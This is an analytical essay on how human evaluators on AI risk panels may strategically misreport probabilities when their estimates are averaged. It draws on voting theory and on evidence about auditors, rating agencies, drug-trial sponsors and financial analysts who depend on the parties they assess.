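Even a limited right of refusal can make a high risk estimate much less likely. Suppose one in five qualified evaluators believes the risk is 8 percent, the rest believe it is 3 percent or less, and a regulator draws a panel of five at random from a large population. The chance that the panel includes at least one alarmed evaluator, and so produces a strategic estimate of 8 percent, is 67 percent. If the developer can veto one member and leave the seat empty, the estimate is 8 percent only if the draw included at least two alarmed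 evaluators, which has a 26 percent chance. For a panel of ten, a single veto lowers the chance from 89 to 62 percent. Larger panels are harder to control with one veto, though a developer with more vetoes could still do it.

Anyone else who appoints evaluators has the same power. If a regulator adds a sixth member who believes the risk is 15 percent, the sincere average rises from 2.9 to 4.9 percent and the strategic estimate from 8 to 15 percent. Taking appointments away from the developer therefore removes its strongest means of influence but gives that influence to someone else. Drawing evaluators at random from a list of qualified people would be safer, provided neither side controls the list.

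### When misreporting has a cost

So far, evaluators can report any number without penalty. Most people would probably find it hard to report 0 for a risk they believe is real, and a false report may damage an evaluator's reputation if anyone finds out. A simple way to include this is to make an evaluator pay for the distance between report and belief. Suppose an evaluator with belief p, target b and weight w chooses a report r to make

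(P − b)² + k(r − p)²

as small as possible. The first term is the discomfort of seeing the pooled estimate miss the target, and the second is the cost of misreporting. The number k sets how heavily that cost counts. Raising r by a small amount raises P by w times as much, so at the best report

w(P − b) + k(r − p) = 0

and therefore

r = p + a(b − P), where a = w/k

The number a is how many points an evaluator adds to their report for every point by which the pooled estimate falls short of their target. It is small when misreporting is costly or when the evaluator has little weight. If all evaluators have the same weight and the same k, averaging their reports gives P = mean belief + a × (mean target − P), or

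P = (mean belief + a × mean target) / (1 + a)

Without ties, the mean target equals the mean belief, so the formula returns the sincere average. The evaluators still exaggerate, but their upward and downward exaggerations cancel out. With ties, only the mean target matters, so a tie that lowers one target cancels a tie that raises another by the same amount. It no longer matters which evaluator has the highest belief, except that a given t takes more points off a high belief than off a low one.

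The formula holds only while everyone's best report lies between 0 and 100 percent. For the five untied evaluators, A's best report is 0.5 − 2.4a percent, which goes below zero when a is greater than about 0.21. After that, A can no longer match the upward exaggeration of the others, and the estimate starts to rise above the average. The equilibrium can still be worked out by replacing every negative report with 0:

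| k | a | Estimate with no ties (percent) | Estimate with E fully tied (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.04 | 5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 6.7 | 2.5 |
| 0 | no limit | 8 | 3 |

When k is 1, an evaluator minds a one-point lie as much as a one-point error in the pooled estimate. Even a full tie to E then lowers the estimate by less than 0.3 points, because E reports about 7.5 percent instead of 9. If all five evaluators were fully tied, the estimate would fall only to 2.4 percent. As evaluators mind lying less, the tie to E makes a bigger difference, which reaches five points when they don't mind it at all. With E tied, the estimate first falls and then rises, because E's report reaches 0 and can go no lower while D pushes the estimate up more.

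On a large panel, members with less weight exaggerate more when lying has no cost, but a cost gives them less reason to exaggerate because a distorted report hardly moves the estimate. With 100 evaluators and a k of 1, a is 0.01. Fully tying five of the ten alarmed evaluators would then lower the estimate from 2.9 to about 2.89 percent, compared with a fall from 10 to 5 percent when lying has no cost. A moderate cost may also explain why the laboratory results that Renault and Trannoy mention fell between the sincere and the strategic prediction.

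Squared distances are a simplification. Under the log payoff, an error of a given number of points matters more to evaluators with low targets, so they would respond more strongly than the formula assumes. The value of k also surely varies from person to person, and a fully tied evaluator with no scruples and no reputation to lose would still report 0, however careful the others were.

Some markets have this kind of cost built in. Duffie and Dworczak (2021), in *Robust benchmark design*, study financial benchmarks calculated from the actual trades of people whose profits depend on the benchmark. They look for the best weighted average for such benchmarks, and their results support the common practice of weighting prices by the volume traded. To move such a benchmark, a trader has to make a real transaction, possibly at a bad price, while an evaluator on a panel only has to report a different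 number.

Misreporting can also stay within limits without an explicit penalty. *Equilibrium in Risk-Sharing Games* (Anthropelos and Kardaras, 2014) models a few financial institutions that agree to share their risks by a fixed formula and declare their beliefs strategically. Each institution tends to overstate the risk in its own portfolio and understate the risk in the others'. But in equilibrium the declared beliefs cannot be arbitrarily far from the real ones, because each institution bears the consequences of its own side of the contract. On a panel that pools reports, everyone shares the consequences of the estimate, and an evaluator who reports 0 bears only a small part of them.

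### When the whole panel leans the same way

If all five evaluators have the same t, every target shrinks in the same proportion. With a t of one half, the strategic estimate falls from 8 to 4 percent. A regulator who knew t could double the result, but a regulator is unlikely to know t, and correcting for the wrong value could be worse than making no correction.

*Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of averaging and studies how a decision-maker should use reports from people who all lean towards the same decision, when each holds a separate piece of evidence that nobody else can check. Adapted to AI evaluation, one of its examples has two evaluators, each with a test result that is equally likely to be bad (−1), neutral (0) or good (+1). The regulator's gain from releasing the model is the sum of the two results. The evaluators' gain is that sum plus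 3, so they always want a release. If a single evaluator knew both results, the regulator could learn nothing from the report, because the evaluator would say whatever led to a release.

With two evaluators, the regulator can do better by promising to

- refuse a release when the reported sum is negative,
- allow it when the sum is 0, and
- allow it only one time in three when the sum is positive.

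An evaluator who reports a bad result as good might secure a release that would otherwise fail. But if the other result is good, the lie pushes the sum above 0 and makes release less likely. Honesty is then at least as good as lying for both evaluators, and the regulator's expected gain is 4/27 instead of zero.

For very large groups, Best and colleagues prove that the best rule of this kind allows a release only when the reported evidence falls within a middle range, and refuses it when the evidence looks either poor or extraordinarily good. On a risk panel, a pooled estimate suspiciously close to zero would count against the model. The rule sometimes blocks the safest models, and the regulator still does worse than it would with full knowledge of the evidence. The rule also works only if the regulator keeps its promise to refuse a release when the reports are most reassuring, which would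 be hard to defend to a developer whose model really was that safe. Misreporting is easier to discourage when evaluators can run the same tests on the same model, because the regulator can compare their results directly.

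## Decisions, information and reputation

The theorem holds even without a common goal, but it also assumes that people value wealth by its logarithm and that society can divide a budget into arbitrarily small amounts. Evaluators are assumed to know one another's beliefs, never change their own, have no reputation to protect, and always find their best report. A real panel would probably violate most of these assumptions, and some matter much more than others.

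### Other kinds of utility

The logarithm matters least. Suppose people value wealth by any function u that rises with wealth, but by less for each extra pound. If society has x when harm occurs and 1 − x when it does not, an evaluator with belief p expects

p u(x) + (1 − p) u(1 − x)

This curve has a single peak, at the division of wealth society would choose if its estimate were p. Society puts more wealth on harm when the pooled estimate P is higher, so the evaluator's payoff also has a single peak in P, at P = p. This is enough for the median formula to apply.

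The exact match with a betting market requires log utility. When the two specialists each give a different disaster a 2 percent chance, their strategic reports under log utility produce a total of 3.92 percent, which is also the share of the money that bettors with the same beliefs would put on the two disasters. Under square-root utility, the equilibrium total is 3.85 percent. If each specialist gave their disaster a 20 percent chance, the totals would be 33.3 percent under log utility and 30.6 percent under square-root utility. In this example, the betting market is therefore still a fair approximation under square-root utility, especially when the probabilities are low.

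### A release threshold

A regulator deciding on a release makes a yes-or-no choice rather than dividing a budget. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, point out that every voter is always pivotal under plain averaging, since any change in a vote changes the result. When the decision depends on a threshold, a report affects it only by moving the estimate across that threshold.

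Suppose the regulator allows a release only when the pooled estimate is below 2 percent. The five evaluators' sincere average is 2.9 percent, so the model fails. If some of them are fully tied and report 0 while the rest stay sincere, the results are:

| Fully tied evaluators | Pooled estimate (percent) | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | Refuse |
| C | 2.5 | Refuse |
| D | 2.3 | Refuse |
| C and D | 1.9 | Release |
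| E | 1.3 | Release |

The developer gains nothing from a tie to C or D alone, but ties to both get the model released. An investigator who checked each low report separately, assuming the other evaluator had reported sincerely, would conclude that neither report changed the decision. The developer also has no reason to want the estimate below 1.9 percent, so even if it successfully influences the panel, the resulting figure may look unremarkable.

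A threshold also changes how the strength of a tie matters. Suppose a release is worth 1 unit to society and serious harm would be a loss of 50 units. An untied evaluator then wants a release if they believe the risk is below 1/50, or 2 percent. C believes the risk is exactly 2 percent, so the slightest tie makes C want the release. D believes it is 3 percent, so D wants the release only if a tie makes it worth more than 1.5 times as much to D. For E, the release would have to be worth more than four times as much. A weaker tie leaves E's preference unchanged, whereas under plain averaging every small tie to E lowered the target a little.

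When everyone is strategic, E can block the release alone. A report of 10 percent from E adds 2 points to the average, which is enough to reach the 2 percent threshold whatever the other four submit. On a panel of 100, one report of 100 percent adds only 1 point, so it takes two such reports to guarantee a refusal. In general, if evaluators who want a refusal report 100 percent and those who want a release report 0, the regulator refuses whenever the share of the panel that wants a refusal is at least as large as the threshold, so a 2 percent threshold lets any 2 percent of the panel block the release.

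The median formula would give the same decision, because its estimate is at or above the threshold exactly when at least that share of the panel has targets at or above the threshold. So the theorem still predicts the decision, but no longer predicts the published estimate. E gets the same refusal by reporting 10 percent or 100 percent, and the published estimate could be 2 percent or 20 percent. Large panels also have some strange equilibria. If all 100 evaluators report 0, none of the worried ones can stop the release alone, so none gains by changing their report, even though two of them together could stop it.

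To get a release from a strategic panel of five, the developer has to win over both D and E, and also C if C leans towards refusal. With a sincere panel, winning over E alone would have been enough.

All this supposes that evaluators know how close the estimate is to the threshold. If they don't, a lie will usually not change the decision. Cutting a report by one point lowers the average on a panel of five by 0.2 points, which changes the decision only if the estimate would otherwise have been less than 0.2 points above the threshold. An evaluator who thinks the estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 5 percent would see about a 5 percent chance of changing the decision, and one who dislikes lying may not think that worthwhile. But if a facilitator announces between rounds that the average is 2.1 percent, the same evaluator knows that a one-point cut will change the decision,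 provided nobody else changes their report.

### When evaluators do not know one another's beliefs

Organisations that assess a model separately are unlikely to know one another's beliefs. Renault and Trannoy (2005), in *The Bayesian Average Voting Game with a Large Population*, studied average voting when each voter knows only their own target and how the others' targets are likely to be distributed. They proved that an equilibrium exists and that each voter has two cut-offs. A voter votes 0 if their target is at or below the lower cut-off, 1 if it is at or above the upper cut-off, and a value between 0 and 1 otherwise.

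As the largest weight on the panel shrinks towards zero, the gap between the cut-offs does too, until almost everyone votes 0 or 1. This is because a voter with a lot of weight may want to adjust the result finely, while one with very little weight can only push it up or down a bit. The result converges to the same value as when everyone's target is public, which is the point where the share of weight held by voters with targets above the estimate equals the estimate. Secrecy would therefore change little for a panel of 100 evaluators. Renault and Trannoy do not fully describe what happens in small groups.

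A simple version can be worked out for five. Suppose each evaluator wants to keep the expected squared distance between the pooled estimate and their target as small as possible. An evaluator with weight w and target b, who expects the others to contribute S to the estimate, reports

(b − S)/w

or 0 or 1 if this falls outside the scale. The report climbs from 0 to 1 as the target climbs from S to S + w, so the gap between the cut-offs is exactly w. It is 20 points wide on a panel of five and one point wide on a panel of 100.

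Each evaluator's belief is now equally likely to be 0.5, 1, 2, 3 or 8 percent, independently of the others, and evaluators know only their own. If R is the average report expected from each evaluator, four colleagues are expected to contribute 4R/5 to the estimate, so an evaluator with target b reports 5b − 4R, or zero if that is negative. Only those who believe 8 percent report anything above zero, so R = (40 − 4R)/5, which makes R about 4.4 percent and E's report about 22 percent. The five evaluators of the running example then produce an estimate of 4.4 percent, compared with 8 percent when they know one another's beliefs. E reports less because another evaluator might also believe 8 percent. The estimate also varies widely between panels. It would be 8.9 percent with two such evaluators and zero with none, which happens in about a third of random panels.

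Secret ties distort the estimate more than public ones here. Suppose E is fully tied and nobody else suspects it. A, B, C and D all report 0 because they expect someone may be pushing the estimate up, E reports 0 to benefit the developer, and the estimate is zero. If the tie were public and the beliefs known, D would report a number high enough to keep the estimate at 3 percent. General suspicion helps only slightly. If everyone knows that any evaluator who believes 8 percent has an even chance of being fully tied, D reports 2.3 percent and the estimate is about 0.5 percent. Disclosure therefore lets untied evaluators compensate, in addition to informing the regulator.

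The collapse to zero depends on measuring errors by squared distance. Under log utility, an estimate of zero is infinitely bad for anyone who thinks harm is possible, so D would not risk reporting 0 if everyone else might do the same. Using log utility would therefore matter a good deal here, though it hardly mattered when beliefs were public.

### When reports carry evidence

Chambers and colleagues assume stubborn beliefs, which may be realistic for people who interpret the same evidence differently. But if E believes the risk is 8 percent because E found a vulnerability that the others missed, the others ought to change their minds when they hear about it. Untied evaluators would then all want the same figure, based on everybody's evidence.

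Averaging is a poor way to find that figure. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, note that two weak signals of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it, and that people fail to recognise this. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous, and two evaluators run independent tests. A bad result multiplies the odds of danger by ten, and a good result divides them by ten. After one bad result, an evaluator should put the chance of danger at about 9 percent. Two bad results justify about 50 percent, but averaging the evaluators' estimates gives 9. The evaluators could correct the average in this case by agreeing to report 50 percent after a bad result. But if one test came out badly and the other well, the average would then be at least 25 percent, although the results cancel and the right answer is 1 percent.

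Averaging can still work well if the designer limits which reports are allowed. In Rosar (2015), *Continuous decisions by a committee*, committee members have private information and possibly interdependent preferences. If the information is uniformly distributed and the limits are chosen optimally, averaging beats taking the median for a committee of any size.

When evaluators are tied and reports carry evidence, much depends on whether the reader can allow for the bias. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which an informed sender makes a statement to a receiver, who then takes a decision that affects them both. The sender can say anything, the statement itself doesn't affect either party's payoff, and both know how their interests differ. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the sender in effect reveals only which of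 several intervals the truth lies in. If the two coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals, the receiver does better the more similar their interests are.

Suppose a tied evaluator and a regulator play this game. The true risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent, only the evaluator knows it, and the evaluator wants the regulator's estimate to be one percentage point below the true risk. The evaluator cannot credibly report an exact figure. If the regulator took reports at face value, the evaluator would subtract a point, and if the regulator added the point back, the evaluator would subtract two. But the evaluator can credibly say whether the risk is below or above 7 percent. The regulator then estimates 3.5 percent in the first case and 8.5 percent in the second. If the risk is exactly 7 percent, the evaluator wants an estimate of 6 percent, which is equally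 far from both. The evaluator therefore prefers to say "below" if the risk is lower than 7 percent and "above" if it is higher.

If the evaluator wanted the estimate to be only half a point too low, three intervals would be possible. If it wanted the estimate to be two and a half points too low or more, the regulator would learn nothing.

The regulator's estimate is still right on average in all these cases. With two intervals, it is 3.5 percent seven times in ten and 8.5 percent three times in ten, which averages 5 percent, the middle of the range. A known bias makes a careful reader's estimate less precise but does not lower it on average. A linear pool does not correct for bias, so a tied evaluator's understatement lowers the estimate unless another evaluator responds.

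To build a correction into the pool, the regulator would have to know the size of each evaluator's tie to the developer. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, studied investors who do not know whether a financial analyst wants to inform them or has other motives. If investors have any doubt about the analyst's motives, the analyst cannot pass on everything they know. Rough categories, like those that brokers use for shares, then arise as equilibria without anyone imposing them. Under certain conditions an honest analyst can credibly pass on bad news about a company, but never good news, because an analyst with a motive to praise the company would say the same.

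Suppose a model is equally likely to have a risk of 1 percent or 9 percent, and the regulator thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the evaluator is tied to the developer and will report 1 percent regardless. The regulator can believe a report of 9 percent, the bad news, because only an untied evaluator would make it. After a report of 1 percent, the chance that the model has the lower risk is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80 percent, so the regulator should estimate the risk at 2.6 percent. Even an honest evaluator reporting 1 percent cannot bring the estimate below that. Doubts about evaluators therefore hurt the developer of a safe model, which gives it a selfish reason to want evaluators whose independence nobody questions. If the regulator instead averages reports mechanically, a report of 1 percent counts as 1 percent, and the developer no longer has this reason.

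Some readers do correct for bias. In *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004) found that large institutional traders allow for the upward bias in analysts' recommendations. But these traders see many recommendations and can check them against later share prices. A regulator who sees a handful of risk reports a year has little evidence for judging how much to correct them.

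### Two kinds of standing

An evaluator's reputation with the developer and its reputation for accuracy may pull it in opposite directions. The first brings contracts, access and jobs, and acts like any other tie to the developer. A reputation for accuracy brings trust from regulators, donors and other researchers, and should keep the evaluator honest, although wanting to look accurate is not quite the same as wanting to be accurate.

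*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2004) compares two theories of what forecasters want. In one, forecasters want the market to think they are well informed, and the market judges their talent by comparing their forecasts with what happens. According to the version published in 2006, forecasters who expect the market to take their forecasts as honest will shade them towards the prior mean, the value everyone expected before receiving any private information.

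For example, suppose everyone expects a quantity to be 4, and a forecaster's private information points to 8. Because that information is imperfect, the forecaster's honest estimate is 6, halfway between the two. If the forecaster announces 6, the market will infer that the private information pointed to 8. But the forecaster expects the outcome to be around 6, and so would look better informed if the market thought the information had pointed to 6. Announcing 5, halfway between 4 and 6, would give that impression.

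A market that understands this will stop taking forecasts at face value. In equilibrium, the forecasts are then imprecise but not shaded, rather like the interval reports in Crawford and Sobel's model. The pull towards the consensus is therefore strongest when forecasts are taken at face value, as they are in a linear pool, which averages them without any correction for shading.

Shading reports towards the consensus can favour the developer even if no evaluator has ties to it. If the consensus on the panel of five is 2 percent and every evaluator moves halfway towards it, the reports become 1.25, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 5 percent. The average falls from 2.9 to 2.45 percent, mainly because E starts furthest from the consensus and so moves the most.

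Ottaviani and Sørensen's other theory predicts the opposite. When only the best forecaster wins a prize, forecasts are too far apart, because someone who agrees with everyone else is unlikely to stand out. An evaluator who hopes to become known as the one who predicted the disaster might likewise move away from other evaluators' forecasts. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines reputation, contests and outright bias in a single model, which seems sensible for AI evaluators, who could easily be influenced by all three.

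Both theories need an outcome to check the forecast against, and catastrophes are rare. Suppose one evaluator always says 2 percent and another always says 8, about models that carry similar risks. Each harmless release favours the first evaluator by a factor of 0.98/0.92, or about 1.07. It would take 48 harmless releases in a row to favour the first evaluator by twenty to one. Separating 0.1 percent from 1 percent to the same degree would take more than 300. Both the models and the evaluators' staff would change greatly long before then.

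In the meantime, low reports look accurate. If the true risk is 8 percent, nothing happens 92 percent of the time, and each time a tied evaluator who reported 0 seems to have been closer to the truth than E, who was exactly right. An evaluator who weighs standing with the developer against a reputation for accuracy is comparing a reaction that can come the day the report arrives with evidence that may never come. Evaluators can also earn a reputation for competence through checkable work, such as finding vulnerabilities that others can confirm, but this does not test whether their probabilities are right.

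Laboratory evidence suggests that reputation also does least to encourage honest reporting when events are rare. In Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani's *Looking into Crystal Balls*, some participants reported on an uncertain state of the world, and others judged how well informed they were by comparing the reports with the truth. The reports were more often truthful when the state was more uncertain, as theory predicts. A 2 percent risk leaves little uncertainty. If an evaluator's test that is right 80 percent of the time signals danger, the risk rises only to about 7.5 percent. Harm is still very unlikely, so an evaluator who must say either "harm" or "no harm" and wants to be proved right will say "no harm" despite the warning. A panel that asks for probabilities avoids the worst of this problem because the evaluator can report 7.5 percent.

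### Do people really exaggerate?

Finally, the theorem assumes that people work out their best report and submit it. Renault and Trannoy mention a laboratory test by Marchese and Montefiori (2011), *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*. Participants voted on how much of a public good to provide, and the average vote set the amount. The experimenters gave each participant a preferred amount, so they could see whether a vote was sincere. They wanted to know whether people would disclose or distort their preferences, because existing theories gave conflicting predictions.

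Later researchers read the results differently. Renault and Trannoy report that Marchese and Montefiori found no strong misrepresentation. Puppe and Rollmann cite the same experiment as consistent with their own finding that people vote for extremes when the best strategy is easy to see. The readings are compatible if some participants exaggerated fully and others hardly at all.

A larger experiment shows that kind of mixture. De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018), in *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, had 168 students vote in groups of 21. Each student received a position from 0 to 20 and voted for a number on the same scale. The result was the average vote, and students earned more the closer it was to their own position. In equilibrium everyone below 10 votes 0 and everyone above 10 votes 20. Each student voted 25 times, in five blocks of five rounds,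 and from the second block on they saw the result after every round.

Among students who knew how the positions were distributed, 44.4 percent of votes were at the extreme that theory predicts and 8.9 percent were exactly sincere. These figures exclude positions where the sincere vote is also the predicted extreme or where theory predicts no extreme vote. Most of the remaining votes were between the two or hard to explain. About a third of these students never voted for their own position. Results were similar for students who did not know the distribution, which fits the idea that private information matters little in large groups.

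Exaggeration depended partly on practice. In the first block, which gave no feedback, only about a quarter of votes were fully strategic. In the second block, among students who did not know the distribution, the share rose from 30 percent in the first two rounds to 51 percent in the last two. Students who had taken a course in game theory were also more likely to vote strategically. Professional evaluators who sat on the same panel year after year would presumably learn too, and they would have far more at stake than students who earned about €13 each.

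Some of the 44.4 percent reflects votes that involved little exaggeration. Students at positions 1 to 3 or 17 to 19 voted strategically 58 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for those near the centre, but a student at position 1 who votes 0 has hardly exaggerated. A student at 9 had more to gain by voting 0 but usually didn't. Some insincere votes were also not calculated. In a further treatment with 84 other students, the median vote decided the outcome, so voting sincerely was the best strategy, yet only about 20 percent of votes were exactly sincere.

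The experiment also cannot show how far strategic voting shifts an average at low probabilities. Its positions were spread evenly from 0 to 20, so the sincere average and the equilibrium were both 10, and the results settled near 10. When all of a panel's beliefs lie near the bottom of the scale, the sincere average and the equilibrium are far apart.

Puppe and Rollmann's experiment is closer in size to a small panel of evaluators. Groups of five divided a budget among three projects, sometimes knowing one another's preferences and sometimes not. When averaging determined the result, participants mostly gave extreme answers if the best strategy was easy to identify, and played the equilibrium less often if it was not.

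This difference could matter a lot for the five evaluators. A, B and C do best by reporting 0, and to see this they only need to notice that the average is too high. E has to calculate, and then defend, a figure several times higher than E's real belief. If E is unwilling to do that and reports sincerely while the other four report 0, the estimate is 1.6 percent, as low as if the developer had fully tied all four.

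## What dependence has done to assessors' reports

Measuring how much dependence lowers the risk an assessor reports requires comparing the report with the truth, or with an independent assessor's report on the same thing. Researchers have little of either for AI risk, and no known study has measured the effect for evaluators who depend on an AI developer. Researchers have looked for it in reports on pollution, bonds, drugs and company earnings, which are easier to check.

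### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler fumes, and sends a report to the regulator, which can fine or close a plant that breaks the limits. Before the trial, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were presumably not taking the readings at all.

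The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A lottery put 233 of them in the treatment group and left 240 as controls.

| | Control plants | Treatment plants |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees in year one; 35,000 to 52,500 in year two, depending on accuracy |
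| Back-checks | A sample late in year two, for research only | A random fifth of readings in both years |

For a back-check, staff from an engineering college visited the plant unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. These colleges never audited plants of this class. Treatment auditors knew that back-checks could happen. Nobody told the auditors of control plants about the back-checks there, and those results did not go to the regulator or affect anyone's pay. So the researchers could compare an auditor's figure with an independent measurement in both groups.

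Auditors reported that 7 percent of control plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boilers, while back-checks found that 59 percent did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings lay between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. A reading just inside the limit passes without looking suspiciously clean, and one would expect a tied evaluator to report risk estimates just under a release threshold for the same reason. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the back-checks.

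In the treatment group this excess fell by 81 percent, to about 5 points, and the average understatement of pollution shrank by nearly 70 percent. Auditors still shaded some results, placing 39 percent of particulate readings just inside the limit, where the back-checks found only 14 percent. Several audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported compliance 18 points less often at treatment plants than at control plants. Because the same firms reported differently depending on who had hired them and whether anyone was checking, the reform did more than attract honest auditors.

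Actual pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at treatment plants than at control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst offenders. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the estimate, which drops to 0.11 if one caps the top 1 percent of readings.

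The trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, the higher fee, the back-checks and the accuracy bonus, because treatment plants got them as a package, but there are some clues. Reported pollution at treatment plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started in the second year, after allowing for trends, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. Auditors who had recently had a client back-checked also became more accurate at control plants, presumably because they realised that someone might check there too. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have changed much, since an unmonitored auditor could take the money and report as before.

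The bundling limits what we can learn from the trial about dependence. An auditor in the control group might file a false reading to please the plant or to save the cost of a measurement that the fee did not cover, whereas a well-funded AI evaluator has only the first reason. Also, about 30 percent of plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, though the compliance results hold after a correction for the kinds of plants that did not file.

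### Who pays for a credit rating

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Rating agencies used to charge the investors who read the ratings, but most large ones now charge the issuer, the company or public body that sells the bond. Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched in July 1974, four years after Moody's. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings before S&P switched. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose to match them.

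The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to lower a bond's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points. It occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating. Using Moody's as the benchmark removes changes that affected all ratings, but it does not show why S&P became more generous. Issuers who pay might also share more information, as *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* suggests. This 2014 study found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they began to charge issuers, and it reinterprets the higher ratings as more informative.

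The disagreement matters for a risk panel. If S&P was pleasing its clients, payment changed the rating it aimed to give. If it had learned more about them, payment improved its beliefs and the higher ratings were more accurate. AI evaluators who accept some dependence in return for access are relying on the second explanation. Both effects could easily occur together, and we can't tell them apart from a change in the average rating.

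Fees give a more direct test. *Rating Agency Fees* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen, 2023) uses the amounts that public bodies in Texas paid to Moody's, S&P and Fitch. With controls for credit risk and the complexity of the bond, issuers who paid more than expected received better ratings. However, the fees were not randomly assigned, so an unmeasured feature of the issuers could explain both the fee and the rating.

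The main evidence on the other side comes from *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025), which compares three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay, and finds that neither payment model produces stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and at best equally accurate. Because the comparison includes only one investor-paid agency, it can't separate the effect of payment from other differences, such as Egan-Jones's methods and staff. But the result counts against assuming that an assessor will be strict because the subject of the assessment isn't paying.

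### Sponsored drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review last updated in 2017 by the medical research network Cochrane, combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors. Sponsored studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. The reviewers rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. Only four papers covered side effects, and the estimate is too imprecise to be of much use.

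Standard checks of study quality do not explain the difference. Sponsored trials were better than other trials at blinding (hiding from participants and staff who was getting which treatment), but their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. A sceptical reader can check a drug trial's conclusion against its data, but has much less data to check a probability of catastrophe against.

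This comparison could mislead because companies may fund trials of better drugs, or test them against weaker ones. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoids much of this problem by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth made the antidepressant Effexor and paid for 14 trials against Prozac, a competitor's drug. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

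Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's advantage over the least effective treatment in the comparison was 49 percent larger when its maker sponsored the trial. Sponsors were not assigned at random, so their trials could differ in ways the data do not record, but differences in dose, length and patients did not explain the effect. Most of it arose because sponsors were more likely to publish trials in which their drug did well. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, the gap shrank considerably. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

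So a sponsor can bias the evidence without any researcher misreporting a result. On a risk panel, a developer could do the same by keeping E's report out of the pool.

Another review suggests that a funder's control over a study matters more than its money. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials and found no statistically significant link between commercial funding and the size of the reported effect. They then split the studies by what each had examined, as they had planned to do. Studies of funding alone showed no exaggeration, while studies of trials in which the funder might have influenced the design, conduct, analysis or reporting showed an average exaggeration of 12 percent, with a margin of error from 3 to 21 percent. The groups of studies were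 small, and Nejstgaard and colleagues call for confirmation. If the finding holds up, an evaluator who takes no money but lets a developer decide what to publish may be more prone to bias than one who is paid but works and publishes freely.

### Analysts with something to gain

Investment banks employ analysts who publish forecasts and recommendations about companies. They also earn fees from some of those companies by arranging share sales and mergers, so an analyst who offends a company may lose the bank a client. In 2003 US regulators reached the Global Settlement with a group of large banks. The settlement penalised the banks and set up barriers between their analysts and deal-makers.

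Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, compared analysts' recommendations before and after the settlement. The bias towards companies with ties to the bank fell substantially at banks that were party to the settlement, but was strong in both periods at other banks. The other banks are an imperfect comparison group because regulators did not choose their targets at random.

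*Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2015) compares US and foreign analysts' recommendations around mergers. Over a 180-day window around the announcement, optimism fell significantly more among US analysts with ties to the deal than among their foreign counterparts, but the evidence was mixed for the 90 days before the announcement.

Analysts who cover banks have a more personal reason to be kind, because one of those banks might hire them. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017), in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, found that such analysts' first earnings forecast of the year is relatively optimistic for a potential employer, and their last is relatively pessimistic. A low final forecast helps the bank because its results can then easily beat the forecast. The same analysts don't show this pattern for banks that are unlikely to hire them, so general optimism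 cannot be the cause. Analysts with a stronger bias were also more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. Potential employers may still differ from other banks in ways that affect forecasts, such as size or complexity.

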